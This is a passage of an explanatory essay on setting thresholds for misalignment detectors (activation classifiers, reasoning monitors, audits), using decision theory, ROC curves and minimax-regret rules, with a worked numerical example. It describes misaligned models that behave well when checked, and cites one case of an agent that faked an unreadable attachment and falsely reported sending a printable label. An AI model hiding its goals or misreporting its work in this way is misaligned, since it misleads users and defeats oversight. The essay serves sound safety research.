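# Choosing thresholds for misalignment detectors when a missed detection could be catastrophic and its cost is poorly known

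## What a misalignment detector's threshold decides

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such a model may behave well while anyone is checking, so ordinary testing can miss it. Researchers have therefore built tests that look for other signs in the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, and the record of its actions. A misalignment detector is any such test that produces a score for how likely the model is to be misaligned. To turn the score into a decision, the developer sets a threshold, then holds the model back if its score reaches the threshold and releases it if not.

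By the 1950s, statisticians had worked out a rule for setting such a threshold, but it requires an estimate of the loss from each kind of mistake. The loss from releasing a misaligned model may be permanent, and estimates of it can differ by orders of magnitude with no way to show which is wrong. Developers still have to choose a threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat those evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

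### Detectors and their errors

One kind of detector is a classifier trained on activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. Each task put some pressure on the agent to mislead its user. They then replayed the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded its activations at one layer, and used them to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the agent made a false claim. The regression scores every token of the agent's text, and the highest token score becomes the transcript's score.

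Another kind of detector reviews the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, describes one the company runs, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. The review runs while the agent works, so a harmful action may already be complete by the time the system stops the conversation.

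An audit takes place after the agent has acted. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the user's request and the full execution record, and had it extract what the agent claimed and what the agent had observed by that point. They then collected three separate judgments on whether the agent misled the user. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. An auditor could detect this lie only by comparing the agent's report with the earlier tool output.

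These systems score episodes of conduct, and Zhang and colleagues state that their labels describe what an agent reported, regardless of what it intended. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a score for the whole model, perhaps the highest or average score over thousands of episodes. The developer must still justify inferring unintended goals from misleading reports. The mathematics of the threshold is the same for single episodes and whole models.

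The developer can make two errors. A false trigger is a hold on an aligned model, and a missed detection is the release of a misaligned model whose score fell below the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives matching definitions for monitors that follow a model's output step by step, and equates the two errors with type I and type II errors in hypothesis testing. The false-trigger rate is the share of *aligned* models that the developer holds, and the miss rate is the share of *misaligned* models that the developer releases. The proportion of held models that are misaligned can't be calculated from these rates alone, because it also depends on how common misalignment is.

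The symbols are as follows.

- *t* is the threshold. The detector triggers when the score *s* is at least *t*.
- *f* is the false-trigger rate and *m* the miss rate. Both depend on *t*: raising it lowers *f* and raises *m*.
- *p* is the prior, the probability that the model is misaligned before anyone has seen its score.
- *C* is the false-trigger cost, what the developer and everyone else lose when an aligned model stays on the shelf. It serves as the unit for all losses.
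- *L* is the missed-detection loss, the loss to expect from releasing a misaligned model. It is already an average over what might happen next. If one such release in ten led to a catastrophe as bad as 1,000,000 false triggers, and the other nine did no harm, *L* would be 100,000*C*.

*C* is how much worse it is to hold an aligned model than to release it, and *L* is how much worse it is to release a misaligned model than to hold it. These differences are easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes a well-known credit dataset whose cost table gave a bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two entries should have been equal, because the bank keeps the same cash whenever it refuses a loan. Similarly, if holding a model loses a month of use whether or not the model is aligned, *L* is the harm from releasing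 a misaligned model minus the value of that month. This correction hardly matters when the harm is equivalent to a hundred or more months of lost use. Elkan also shows that a choice between two actions with two possible states depends on the costs only through a single number, which here is the ratio *L/C*.

### The standard rule

The total risk of a threshold, in the sense of the average loss per model tested, is

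*risk* = *p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

The first term is the chance that the model is misaligned and passes the detector, times the resulting loss. The second is the chance that the model is aligned and the developer withholds it, times the resulting loss.

To find the threshold that makes the sum smallest, consider all the models that would receive one particular score *s*. Let *g*₁(*s*) stand for how common that score is among misaligned models and *g*₀(*s*) for how common it is among aligned ones. Releasing these models adds *p* × *g*₁(*s*) × *L* to the risk, and holding them adds (1 − *p*) × *g*₀(*s*) × *C*. Holding is at least as good when

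*g*₁(*s*) / *g*₀(*s*) ≥ (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pL*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times as likely that score is from a misaligned model as from an aligned one. The right side depends only on the prior and the costs, not on the detector.

An equivalent form uses the posterior *q*, the probability of misalignment after the score is in. Release then has an expected loss of *qL* and a hold has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*C*, so the developer should hold when

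*q* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 100*C*, the developer should hold any model with a posterior of at least 1 in 101, a little under 1%. The prior does not appear separately in this version because the posterior already includes it.

A single cut-off on the score is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio rule only if higher scores are always stronger evidence of misalignment. But if misaligned models' scores were more spread out than aligned models' scores, an unusually low score could also be evidence of misalignment, and the best rule would hold models with either very high or very low scores.

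The derivation is old. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, traces the general framework to Abraham Wald, who between 1939 and 1950 recast statistics as the choice of a function from data to actions. Textbook versions, such as TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule*, allow a separate cost for each of the four combinations of decision and truth and arrive at the same likelihood-ratio test. Engineers instead came to threshold problems through signal detection theory, which began with electronic signals in the 1950s and then spread to psychology and medical diagnosis, according to Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*.

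Kaur applies the rule to the choice between deploying an AI model and delaying it. If a regulator starts from even odds that the model is dangerous and counts an unsafe deployment as 100 times worse than a needless delay, release requires evidence at least 100 times likelier from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one. A test of 915 prompts that draws no harmful output is enough if the dangerous model would fail on 1% of prompts and the acceptable model on 0.5%. If those rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the test needs 92,097 prompts. If the regulator instead starts from a 1% probability that the model is dangerous, the same loss ratio requires almost no evidence, because the prior odds of 99 to 1 that the model is acceptable nearly match it.

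### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives a detector a false-trigger rate and a detection rate (1 − *m*). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-trigger rate as the threshold varies. One end of the curve is the policy of holding nothing, and the other is the policy of holding everything. Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% would catch 95 of the cancers and alarm 50 of the healthy women. Both results lie on the same curve because the radiologist's skill is unchanged.

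The slope of the curve at each point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold. The best point is therefore where the slope equals (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pL*). The National Academies' *Appendix D* derives this result for diagnostic tests by minimising the combined burden of both errors. As *L* grows, the required slope falls and the best point moves toward the flat upper end of the curve, where each further gain in detection brings many more false triggers. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) concludes that a threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if it cannot adjust the threshold when the stakes change.

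Researchers often summarize the whole curve with one number, the area under it, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen misaligned model scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC covers every threshold, including those no sensible developer would use, and doesn't depend on *p* or *L*, so it can't be used to choose a threshold. It also isn't a reliable way to rank two detectors, because curves with the same area can cross. The activation classifier of Zhang and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.979 for false claims, yet it caught 19% of the offending transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 57% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. A detector with bell-shaped scores and nearly the same AUROC, such as the one in the example below, would catch about 75%, 83% and 91% at those rates, which is much better at 1% and 2% but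 worse at 5%.

The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues had only 37 offending transcripts, and they set false-alarm rates per turn of the agent's work but counted detections per transcript. Runs on their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* avoids this mismatch by counting an alarm at any step as an alarm on the whole sequence. A developer deciding whether to release a model would likewise want the false-alarm rate per model.

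### A running example

In a made-up example that allows exact calculation, 1% of models are misaligned. The detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for aligned models and 3 for misaligned models. The AUROC is about 0.98. The example doesn't show how closely real detectors match this, especially at very low miss rates.

For these distributions the likelihood ratio of a score *s* is *e* raised to the power 3*s* − 4.5. It passes through 1 at *s* = 1.5, halfway between the means. Setting it equal to (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pL*), which is 99*C/L*, and solving for the score gives the threshold:

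*t* = 1.5 + ln(99*C/L*) / 3.

The table gives the result when the developer knows *L* exactly.

| Known loss *L* | Hold when posterior reaches | Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Miss rate | Triggers that are correct | Risk per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100*C* | 0.99% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 12% | 0.13*C* |
| 10,000*C* | 0.01% | −0.04 | 52% | 0.12% | 1.9% | 0.63*C* |
| 1,000,000*C* | 0.0001% | −1.57 | 94% | 0.00024% | 1.1% | 0.96*C* |

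The detector reduces expected loss much more at *L* = 100*C* than at *L* = 1,000,000*C*, although its accuracy is the same. At *L* = 100*C*, the expected loss per model is 1.00*C* if the developer releases every model, 0.99*C* if it holds every model, and 0.13*C* if it uses the detector. At *L* = 1,000,000*C*, a developer without the detector would hold every model, again at 0.99*C*, and using the detector lowers that by only about 0.03*C*. The reduction is small because release is now worth the risk only when an aligned model is at least about 10,000 times more likely than a misaligned one to produce the score, and few aligned models score that low.

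The percentages in the column on correct triggers depend on how common misaligned models are. At *L* = 100*C*, the detector catches 93% of misaligned models and wrongly stops only 7% of aligned ones, yet about 88% of the models it stops are aligned. This is because only 10 of every 1,000 models are misaligned. The detector triggers on about 9 of those 10 and about 67 of the 990 aligned models, so only about 12% of its 76 triggers are correct. If half of all models were misaligned, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 93% of its triggers.

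So a trigger on its own is weak evidence that a particular model is misaligned, but it can still be a good reason to hold the model. For the average held model, the posterior probability of misalignment is 12%, so the expected loss is about 12*C* from releasing it and 0.88*C* from holding it. Elkan makes a similar point about banks, which can be right to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. OpenAI likewise says that a flag from its own monitoring means the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

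Reading a detector's output as a probability can also mislead when the prior is low, because classifiers are often trained on data in which half the examples are bad. Elkan gives the formula for converting such an output to a different base rate. If only 1% of models are misaligned, an output of 90% from a classifier trained on balanced data becomes a posterior of about 8%. Comparing the raw 90% with *C*/(*C* + *L*) would therefore overstate how likely the model is to be misaligned.

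A developer can also work backwards from a threshold to the loss that would justify it. A long-standing convention in hypothesis testing, which Manski contrasts with Wald's approach, caps the type I error rate in advance, usually at 5%, without considering the losses from errors. In the running example, a false-trigger rate of 5% is optimal only if *L* is about 64*C*, and a rate of 1% only if *L* is about 8*C*. A rate of 0.1% implies that releasing a misaligned model is slightly less bad than delaying an aligned one. A developer who picks a false-trigger rate because it is customary is unknowingly assuming a value for *L*, and probably a very low one.

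Now suppose the developer knows only that *L* lies between 100*C* and 1,000,000*C*. Each tenfold increase in *L* lowers the threshold by 0.77, so the four tenfold steps across this range lower it by 3.07, slightly more than the distance between the average aligned score and the average misaligned one. Measuring the detector better would not help, because the example already assumes that both score distributions are known perfectly and only *L* is unknown. The standard rule gives a threshold for each value of *L* but no way to choose among those values, and the resulting policies range from releasing 93% of aligned models to releasing 6% of them.

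## Setting the threshold by average loss

A developer who doesn't know *L* can still judge how plausible its different values are. The expected-loss rule treats those judgments as probabilities and picks the threshold with the lowest probability-weighted average loss. Wang and Tang (2012) note in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* that practitioners often can't state a single cost for an error, either because they have little sense of its size or because it changes with circumstances. Averaging handles both cases in the same way. The rule applies expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the orthodox normative theory of choice.

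### The case for averaging

The best-known defence is by the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived the rule in 1954 from axioms about preferences. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C (transitivity). Under his sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same result unless some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on their results in that event. So if two release policies have different results only when *L* exceeds 100,000*C*, the developer should consider only that case when choosing between them.

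Savage inferred people's probabilities from their preferences instead of assuming them. In his account, someone finds one event likelier than another if she would rather win a prize when the first happens than win the same prize when the second happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that preferences satisfying all his axioms match expected utility under exactly one probability function. A developer who accepts the axioms must therefore use the same probabilities for *L* when setting thresholds as when deciding how much to spend on security.

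Another argument for consistency requires no axioms. Suppose two teams at one company test equal numbers of models with the detector from the running example. One team assumes that *L* is 10,000*C* and holds 52% of its aligned models. The other assumes 1,000,000*C* and holds 94%. Together they hold 73%. If both moved to a threshold of −0.24, they would miss the same total number of misaligned models but hold only about 60% of the aligned ones. As long as a missed detection is equally bad for both teams, this is an improvement whatever the true value of *L*. The company should therefore use one value of *L*, although this argument doesn't determine which.

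A more familiar defence is that maximising expected utility works well in the long run, because the average result of many independent gambles approaches the expected result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections: people make many decisions only a few times, and repeated decisions may not be independent. Both apply to releasing AI models. If the developer is unsure how harmful misaligned models are in general, that uncertainty affects every release and doesn't average out over more releases. Even if the losses from missed detections were independent draws from the distribution used below, it would take about 250,000 missed detections to bring the standard error of the average loss down to 10% of the mean.

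Savage's argument doesn't depend on the decision being repeated, but it assumes that for every outcome, some act would produce it in every state of the world. The encyclopedia questions whether any act could bring total bliss to everyone in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity, so the assumption is awkward for a rule about catastrophes. The example of the two teams avoids this assumption because it only counts errors.

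### Why only the mean of *L* matters

The standard formula for risk contains *L* only once, as a multiplier, so averaging it over the possible values of *L* just replaces *L* with its mean, *L̄*. The best threshold is therefore the one the standard rule gives for a known loss of *L̄*. For example, a developer who is certain that *L* is 500,000*C* should choose the same threshold as one who thinks that zero and 1,000,000*C* are equally likely. This holds only if the loss is unrelated to the score among misaligned models.

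It also requires a scale on which twice the number means twice as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet rates 0, carrying an umbrella rates 5, and staying dry without one rates 10, taking the umbrella has the higher average rating, 5 to 4. Ratings of 2, 4 and 8 put the outcomes in the same order, but now leaving the umbrella at home has the higher average, 4.4 to 4. So to use the rule, a developer has to say how many needless delays would be as bad as one catastrophe, not just that a catastrophe is worse than a delay.

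Sometimes the developer can tell before the test that one model would do more damage than another. Elkan describes a bank that loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent payment and loses $20 when it refuses a legitimate one. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it reaches about 2%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) recommends a separate threshold for each case when costs differ. The developer should likewise set a lower threshold for a model that will run industrial equipment than for one that will sort photographs.

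The same work describes an empirical alternative, in which the developer adds up the costs at each candidate threshold on a set of test cases and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. This relies less on the formula, but the developer still has to assign a cost to each missed detection.

### The running example with an uncertain loss

Suppose the developer's median estimate of *L* is 10,000*C*, with a 5% chance that it is below 100*C* and a 5% chance that it is above 1,000,000*C*. A lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of *L* follows a bell curve, fits all three figures. The bell curve's standard deviation is ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.80. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times *e* raised to half the square of that standard deviation. Here the multiplier is about 50, so the mean is about 500,000*C*.

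The table compares four policies. The last column averages over the whole distribution of *L*, whichever figure the developer used to set the threshold.

| Figure used for *L* | Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Miss rate | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 10,000*C* | −0.04 | 52% | 0.12% | 6.50*C* |
| Mean, about 500,000*C* | −1.34 | 91% | 0.0007% | 0.937*C* |
| 95th percentile, 1,000,000*C* | −1.57 | 94% | 0.00024% | 0.945*C* |
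| None: hold every model | n/a | 100% | 0% | 0.990*C* |

Using the median is far worse than having no detector and holding every model. It releases almost half of the aligned models, but also about one misaligned model in 840, at an average loss of 500,000*C* each. Overestimating *L* does much less damage. Even the most extreme overestimate only leads the developer to hold every model, which raises the loss about 0.05*C* above the lowest achievable.

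In this distribution *L* falls below its mean 92% of the time, so a developer who uses the mean will usually have been too strict in hindsight. Earthquake engineers face a similar choice, because their models produce a wide range of estimates of how often strong shaking will hit a site. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that a decision based on a single figure should always use the mean of those estimates rather than a percentile such as the median.

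One reason to agree is that the median of *L*, unlike its mean, depends on how the analyst classifies the uncertainty. *L* is already an average over what might happen after a release. If the analyst knew that individual releases of misaligned models cause losses with exactly the lognormal frequencies above, *L* would be 500,000*C* for certain, and so would its median. If the analyst instead thinks that all such releases cause the same loss but doesn't know which, the median of *L* is 10,000*C*. The next missed detection has the same chance of each possible loss in both cases, but a rule based on the median would use a figure 50 times higher in the first.

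Means are also easier to combine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in Regulatory Guide 1.174, endorses adding the mean risks to a nuclear plant from separate hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes. Medians cannot be added in this way. Suppose a misaligned model could cause harm by ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000*C* and otherwise causing none. The median loss from each route is zero, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 65%, and the median total loss is 1,000,000*C*.

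A high mean also makes the rule require very accurate probabilities. At 500,000*C*, the developer should release a model only if its posterior probability of misalignment is below about 2 in a million, so an error too small to notice in most uses of a classifier could reverse the decision. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that cost-based thresholds depend heavily on accurate probabilities and don't guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident.

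### When quiet models are more dangerous

In the example so far, a misaligned model is assumed to do as much harm with a low score as with a high one. But low-scoring misaligned models may do more harm, because concealing a goal well takes skill, and a skilled model may also be able to do more damage. They may instead do less harm if the most dangerous goals leave the clearest traces in a model's activations or reasoning.

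If loss and score are related, the developer needs *L̄*(*s*), the mean loss among misaligned models with score *s*. The standard rule then applies with *L̄*(*s*) in place of *L*, so the likelihood ratio that justifies a hold varies with the score.

Suppose that a misaligned model's expected loss doubles for each point lower it scores, while the mean over all misaligned models stays at 500,000*C*. The threshold then drops from −1.34 to −2.55, and the false-trigger rate rises from 91% to 99.5%. For example, a model that scores −1.5 has only about a 1 in 800,000 probability of being misaligned. If loss and score are unrelated, releasing it has an expected loss of 0.63*C*, slightly less than the cost of holding it. With the doubling, a misaligned model with that score would cause an expected loss of about 9,000,000*C*, so the expected loss from releasing the model rises to 11*C*, more than the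 cost of holding it.

If the expected loss from a missed detection rose more steeply as the score fell, the score could become useless for the decision. In the running example, each one-point fall in the score makes misalignment about 20 times less likely relative to alignment. If each one-point fall also made the expected loss 20 times larger, the two effects would cancel and the decision would be the same at every score. If the loss rose even faster, the lowest scores would be the most worrying.

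Fundraisers have met the same problem. KDD Cup's *Documentation to Accompany KDD-CUP-98* (1998) describes a data-mining contest based on a mailing by the charity Paralyzed Veterans of America. In the training data, 5.1% of recipients gave, the average gift was $15.62, and each package cost $0.68 to send. If the size of a gift were unrelated to the chance of receiving one, the charity should have written to anyone with at least a 4.4% chance of giving. But it had found that the most likely donors often gave the least, so a model that predicted only who would respond would tend to exclude the largest donors. A 1% chance of a $200 gift is worth $2 on average, almost three times the cost of the package. The organisers therefore asked contestants to predict the amount of each gift, and judged them on net revenue.

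The charity could estimate this relationship because it had thousands of past gifts to study. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001), which uses the same data, points out that the cases with known costs are not representative of all cases. This problem would be worse for misaligned models. Developers can most easily study the ones that have been caught, and if the better-hidden ones are more harmful, cost estimates based on the caught ones will be too low.

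The loss may also be related to the prior. Suppose a developer finds two views of AI equally credible. On the first, 1.9% of models are misaligned and *L* is 900,000*C*. On the second, 0.1% are misaligned and *L* is 100,000*C*. The average prior is 1% and the average loss is 500,000*C*, but most misaligned models would occur under the first view, where the loss is larger. The rule therefore requires the mean loss *given that a model is misaligned*, which is 860,000*C*.

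### What it is worth to know *L* better

Research on how much harm a misaligned model could do might narrow the range of *L*. Under the expected-loss rule, such research has value only if its results could change the threshold, and we can calculate that value for the running example.

With the lognormal distribution, the best threshold has an average loss of 0.94*C* per model tested. If the developer could learn *L* exactly before setting the threshold, it would choose a different threshold for each value of *L*, and its average loss would fall to 0.60*C*. Knowing *L* exactly would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.34*C* per model. A developer that expected to test 30 models should be willing to accept up to about ten needless holds in exchange for that knowledge. Most of the gain comes from holding fewer aligned models when *L* turns out to be lower than the mean, since the average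 false-trigger rate would fall from 91% to 51%.

Much cheaper research could provide most of this benefit. Learning only whether *L* is above or below 10,000*C* is worth 0.23*C* per model, about two-thirds of the value of knowing *L* exactly. If *L* is below 10,000*C*, its mean falls to about 2,600*C* and the best false-trigger rate falls to 34%. If *L* is above 10,000*C*, its mean rises to about 1,000,000*C* and the best false-trigger rate rises only slightly, to 94%.

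Estimating very large losses more precisely would barely improve this decision. A developer who already knew that *L* was above 1,000,000*C* would hold nearly every model anyway, so learning the exact figure would be worth less than 0.03*C* per model. Knowing *L* is also worth only about 0.03*C* to a developer without a detector, who must either release all models or hold them all. Holding them all is better unless *L* is below 99*C*, which has only a 5% chance of being true.

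### How much depends on the tail

The main objection to the expected-loss rule is that the mean comes mostly from the part of the distribution people know least about. In the running example, the worst 5% of cases contribute 88% of the mean, the worst 1% contribute 68%, and the worst 0.1% contribute 39%. Jon Ake of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes a similar difficulty with earthquake hazard. The mean at a site is sensitive to uncertainty in each part of the model, so analysts must explicitly include every important source.

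The developer's three estimates don't determine the mean, either. If losses were capped at 1,000,000*C*, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles would be unchanged, but the mean would fall to about 112,000*C* and the false-trigger rate to 80%. If the distribution were instead a wider lognormal with the same median and a 95th percentile of 3,000,000*C*, the mean would rise to about 4,100,000*C* and the false-trigger rate to 98%. Some distributions have tails so heavy that the mean is infinite. The threshold changes less than the mean does, because it depends on the logarithm of *L̄*, but the developer would still release 20% of aligned models with the capped losses and 2% with the wider lognormal.

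A defender of the rule can reply that other ways of setting a threshold also make assumptions about extreme losses, often without stating them. Suppose a developer distrusts all such estimates and decides to hold no more than half of its aligned models. A false-trigger rate of 50% minimises average loss only if the mean of *L* is about 8,900*C*. In the lognormal example, losses below the 95th percentile alone contribute about 62,000*C* to the mean, so the rule would hold 74% of aligned models even if the worst 5% of cases did no harm. Including those cases raises the rate to 91%. A developer who settles for 50% is therefore disregarding its own estimates of the less extreme losses as well as the extreme ones.

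This reply shows that every threshold implies an assumption about the tail, which counts in the rule's favour. But it gives the developer no way to choose between tails, and an average over the candidates is dominated by the more pessimistic one. If the developer gives equal weight to the versions with means of 112,000*C* and 4,100,000*C*, the combined mean is about 2,100,000*C* and the false-trigger rate is 97%, almost the same as with the more pessimistic version alone.

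## Setting the threshold by worst case or worst regret

A developer with no grounds for choosing between tails can use only the range of *L*, here 100*C* to 1,000,000*C*, without assigning probabilities within it. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, follows Daniel Ellsberg in using "ambiguity" for situations where the decision maker can list the possible states of the world but does not assign them probabilities. The prior and the detector's error rates are still known.

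### The case against inventing a distribution

Manski objects to averaging because of where the probabilities come from. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The lognormal curve in the previous section is a strong assumption, because nothing the developer knew about misaligned models favoured it over curves with other tails.

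Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for stating conclusions from such assumptions as if they were certain. He argues that a planner who does this maximises welfare in a world where the assumptions are true, which may not be the actual world, and also fails to see the value of further research. The second criticism applies to someone who treats 500,000*C* as a known fact, but not to a careful user of the expected-loss rule, who can calculate the value of better information.

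He also answers Savage's axioms by pointing out that they require a person's choices to be consistent with each other but don't require the implied probabilities to have any connection with reality. A developer could satisfy every axiom while being certain that misaligned models are harmless.

Even without probabilities, the developer can rule out some thresholds. At every value of *L* in the range, a threshold above 1.50 has a higher expected loss than 1.50, and a threshold below −1.57 has a higher expected loss than −1.57. Decision theorists call such options dominated. Holding every model is also dominated, as long as *L* can't exceed 1,000,000*C*. The remaining thresholds range from holding 7% of aligned models to holding 94%. *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty* (2024), a set of Manski's lecture slides, states that there is no optimal way to choose among undominated options,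 only various reasonable ways.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, writes that careful study of admissibility, the requirement that a rule not be dominated, leads almost inexorably to personal probabilities. In the running example, each undominated threshold implies a mean of *L* between 100*C* and 1,000,000*C*, but admissibility doesn't determine which mean the developer should believe.

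### The worst case

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) studied minimax strategies, which minimize the worst possible expected loss. The strongest argument for using one here is that the developer can then state the largest expected loss its policy could have, and disagreement about the probabilities assigned to *L* would not change that figure.

When *C* is fixed, a larger *L* means a larger expected loss at any threshold, so the worst case is always the maximum, *L* = 1,000,000*C*. The developer sets the threshold at −1.57, as if *L* were certain to have that value, and holds 94% of aligned models. This guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.96*C* per model. If *L* has no maximum, the worst case is unlimited at every threshold that releases any misaligned models, so the developer must hold every model.

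Wang and Tang prove a more general version. They call each possible pair of error costs a scenario, and say that one scenario dominates another if both of its costs are at least as high. If one scenario dominates all the others, the minimax threshold is the best threshold for that scenario. Otherwise, however many scenarios there are, it is either the best threshold for one of them or the minimax threshold for two of them. The proof assumes that the trade-off between the two error rates is a convex curve.

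This matters when *C* is also uncertain. Suppose *C* could be anywhere from 1 to 10 units and *L*, independently, anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000. The dominating scenario has both at their maximum, so *L/C* is 100,000 and the false-trigger rate falls to 79%. The minimax rule has become less strict because the cost of delay is more uncertain.

If missed detections cost more in one scenario and needless delays cost more in the other, which scenario is worse can depend on the threshold. Suppose that in one scenario a needless delay costs 1 unit and a missed detection costs 1,000,000. In the other, the model is more useful and less destructive, so a delay costs 10 units and a missed detection 1,000. Lowering the threshold reduces the expected loss in the first scenario and eventually raises it in the second. The two expected losses are equal at the minimax threshold of −0.27, where each is 6.0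 units and the false-trigger rate is 61%.

A developer who is unsure about *C* should measure the costs of delays and missed detections in a unit other than the cost of a delay. Wang and Tang warn that rescaling scenarios separately makes their total costs incomparable. If the second scenario were rescaled so that a delay cost 1 unit there too, a missed detection in it would appear to cost 100 units, the first scenario would seem to dominate, and the developer would hold 94% of aligned models. In the original units, that policy has an expected loss of 9.3 in the second scenario.

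The minimax rule can also lead a developer to ignore the detector completely. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024) study a choice between a status quo and a new policy, using normally distributed data. They prove that keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a minimax policy if the status quo is at least as good as the new policy in at least one possible state of the world, and its worst outcome in such states is as bad as its worst outcome over all states.

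Suppose the developer refuses to put a probability on either misalignment or *L*, and holding a model is the status quo, with a value of zero. Releasing an aligned model gains *C*, and releasing a misaligned one loses *L*. Both conditions are met, because holding gives zero in every state. Any threshold would release some misaligned models, so its expected result for a misaligned model is negative. Holding everything guarantees zero, so the minimax policy is to hold every model, even if *L* is only 100*C* and the detector is a hundred times more accurate. In the running example, the minimax policy still uses the scores only because the developer knows that 99% of models are aligned.

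The second condition fails if holding has its worst outcome when release would have been right, as when an aligned model that was held back might have prevented a disaster. It also fails if the developer counts the forgone benefit of an aligned model as a loss of *C*, because holding then has its worst outcome when the model is aligned. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that when both options are equally unknown, every policy is typically minimax, which gives the developer no guidance.

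### The worst regret

In 1951 Savage criticised minimax as pessimistic and proposed measuring each choice by its regret, the difference between its loss and that of the best choice in the same state of the world. Under the minimax rule, the developer's expected loss is 0.93*C* if *L* is 100*C*, whereas the best threshold for that *L* would give 0.13*C*. This regret of 0.80*C* doesn't affect the minimax choice, because both losses are below the worst case. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Manski favours it because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best achievable in every state.

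We can apply the rule to one model after seeing its score. With posterior *q*, the expected losses are still *qL* for release and (1 − *q*)*C* for a hold. The regret from release is greatest when *L* is at its maximum, *L*ₘₐₓ, and equals *qL*ₘₐₓ − (1 − *q*)*C*. The regret from a hold is greatest when *L* is at its minimum, *L*ₘᵢₙ, and equals (1 − *q*)*C* − *qL*ₘᵢₙ. The developer should hold if the second is no larger than the first, which rearranges to

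*q* / (1 − *q*) ≥ *C* / [(*L*ₘᵢₙ + *L*ₘₐₓ) / 2].

This is the standard rule with *L* at the midpoint of its range, about 500,000*C*. The threshold is −1.34 and the false-trigger rate is 91%. The mean of the lognormal in the previous section gave the same result by coincidence. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Robust Forecasting*, solve the reverse problem, where the costs of the two errors are known but the probability lies somewhere in an interval. Their minimax-regret forecaster acts as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval whenever the choice is in doubt.

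The developer can instead apply the rule to the threshold as a whole, before any test. At a fixed threshold, expected loss is a straight line in *L*. The lowest achievable loss, plotted against *L*, is a curve that flattens as *L* grows. Regret is the gap between the line and the curve, which is always widest at one end of the range, so we need to check only *L* = 100*C* and *L* = 1,000,000*C*. Lowering the threshold increases regret at the low end and reduces it at the high end, so the worst regret is smallest when the two are equal.

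With a 1% prior, the missed-detection term of the risk is *m* × *C* at the low end and 10,000 × *m* × *C* at the high end. The false-trigger term is the same at both and cancels. Setting the regrets equal therefore gives

9,999 × *m* = 0.957 − 0.133,

where the numbers on the right are the lowest achievable losses at the two ends, in units of *C*. The miss rate is then 0.0082%, which requires a threshold of −0.77 and a false-trigger rate of 78%. The maximum regret is 0.64*C* per model, compared with 0.77*C* for the threshold of −1.34. This is the threshold that the standard rule would give for a known loss of about 89,000*C*.

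### Why the two regret thresholds differ

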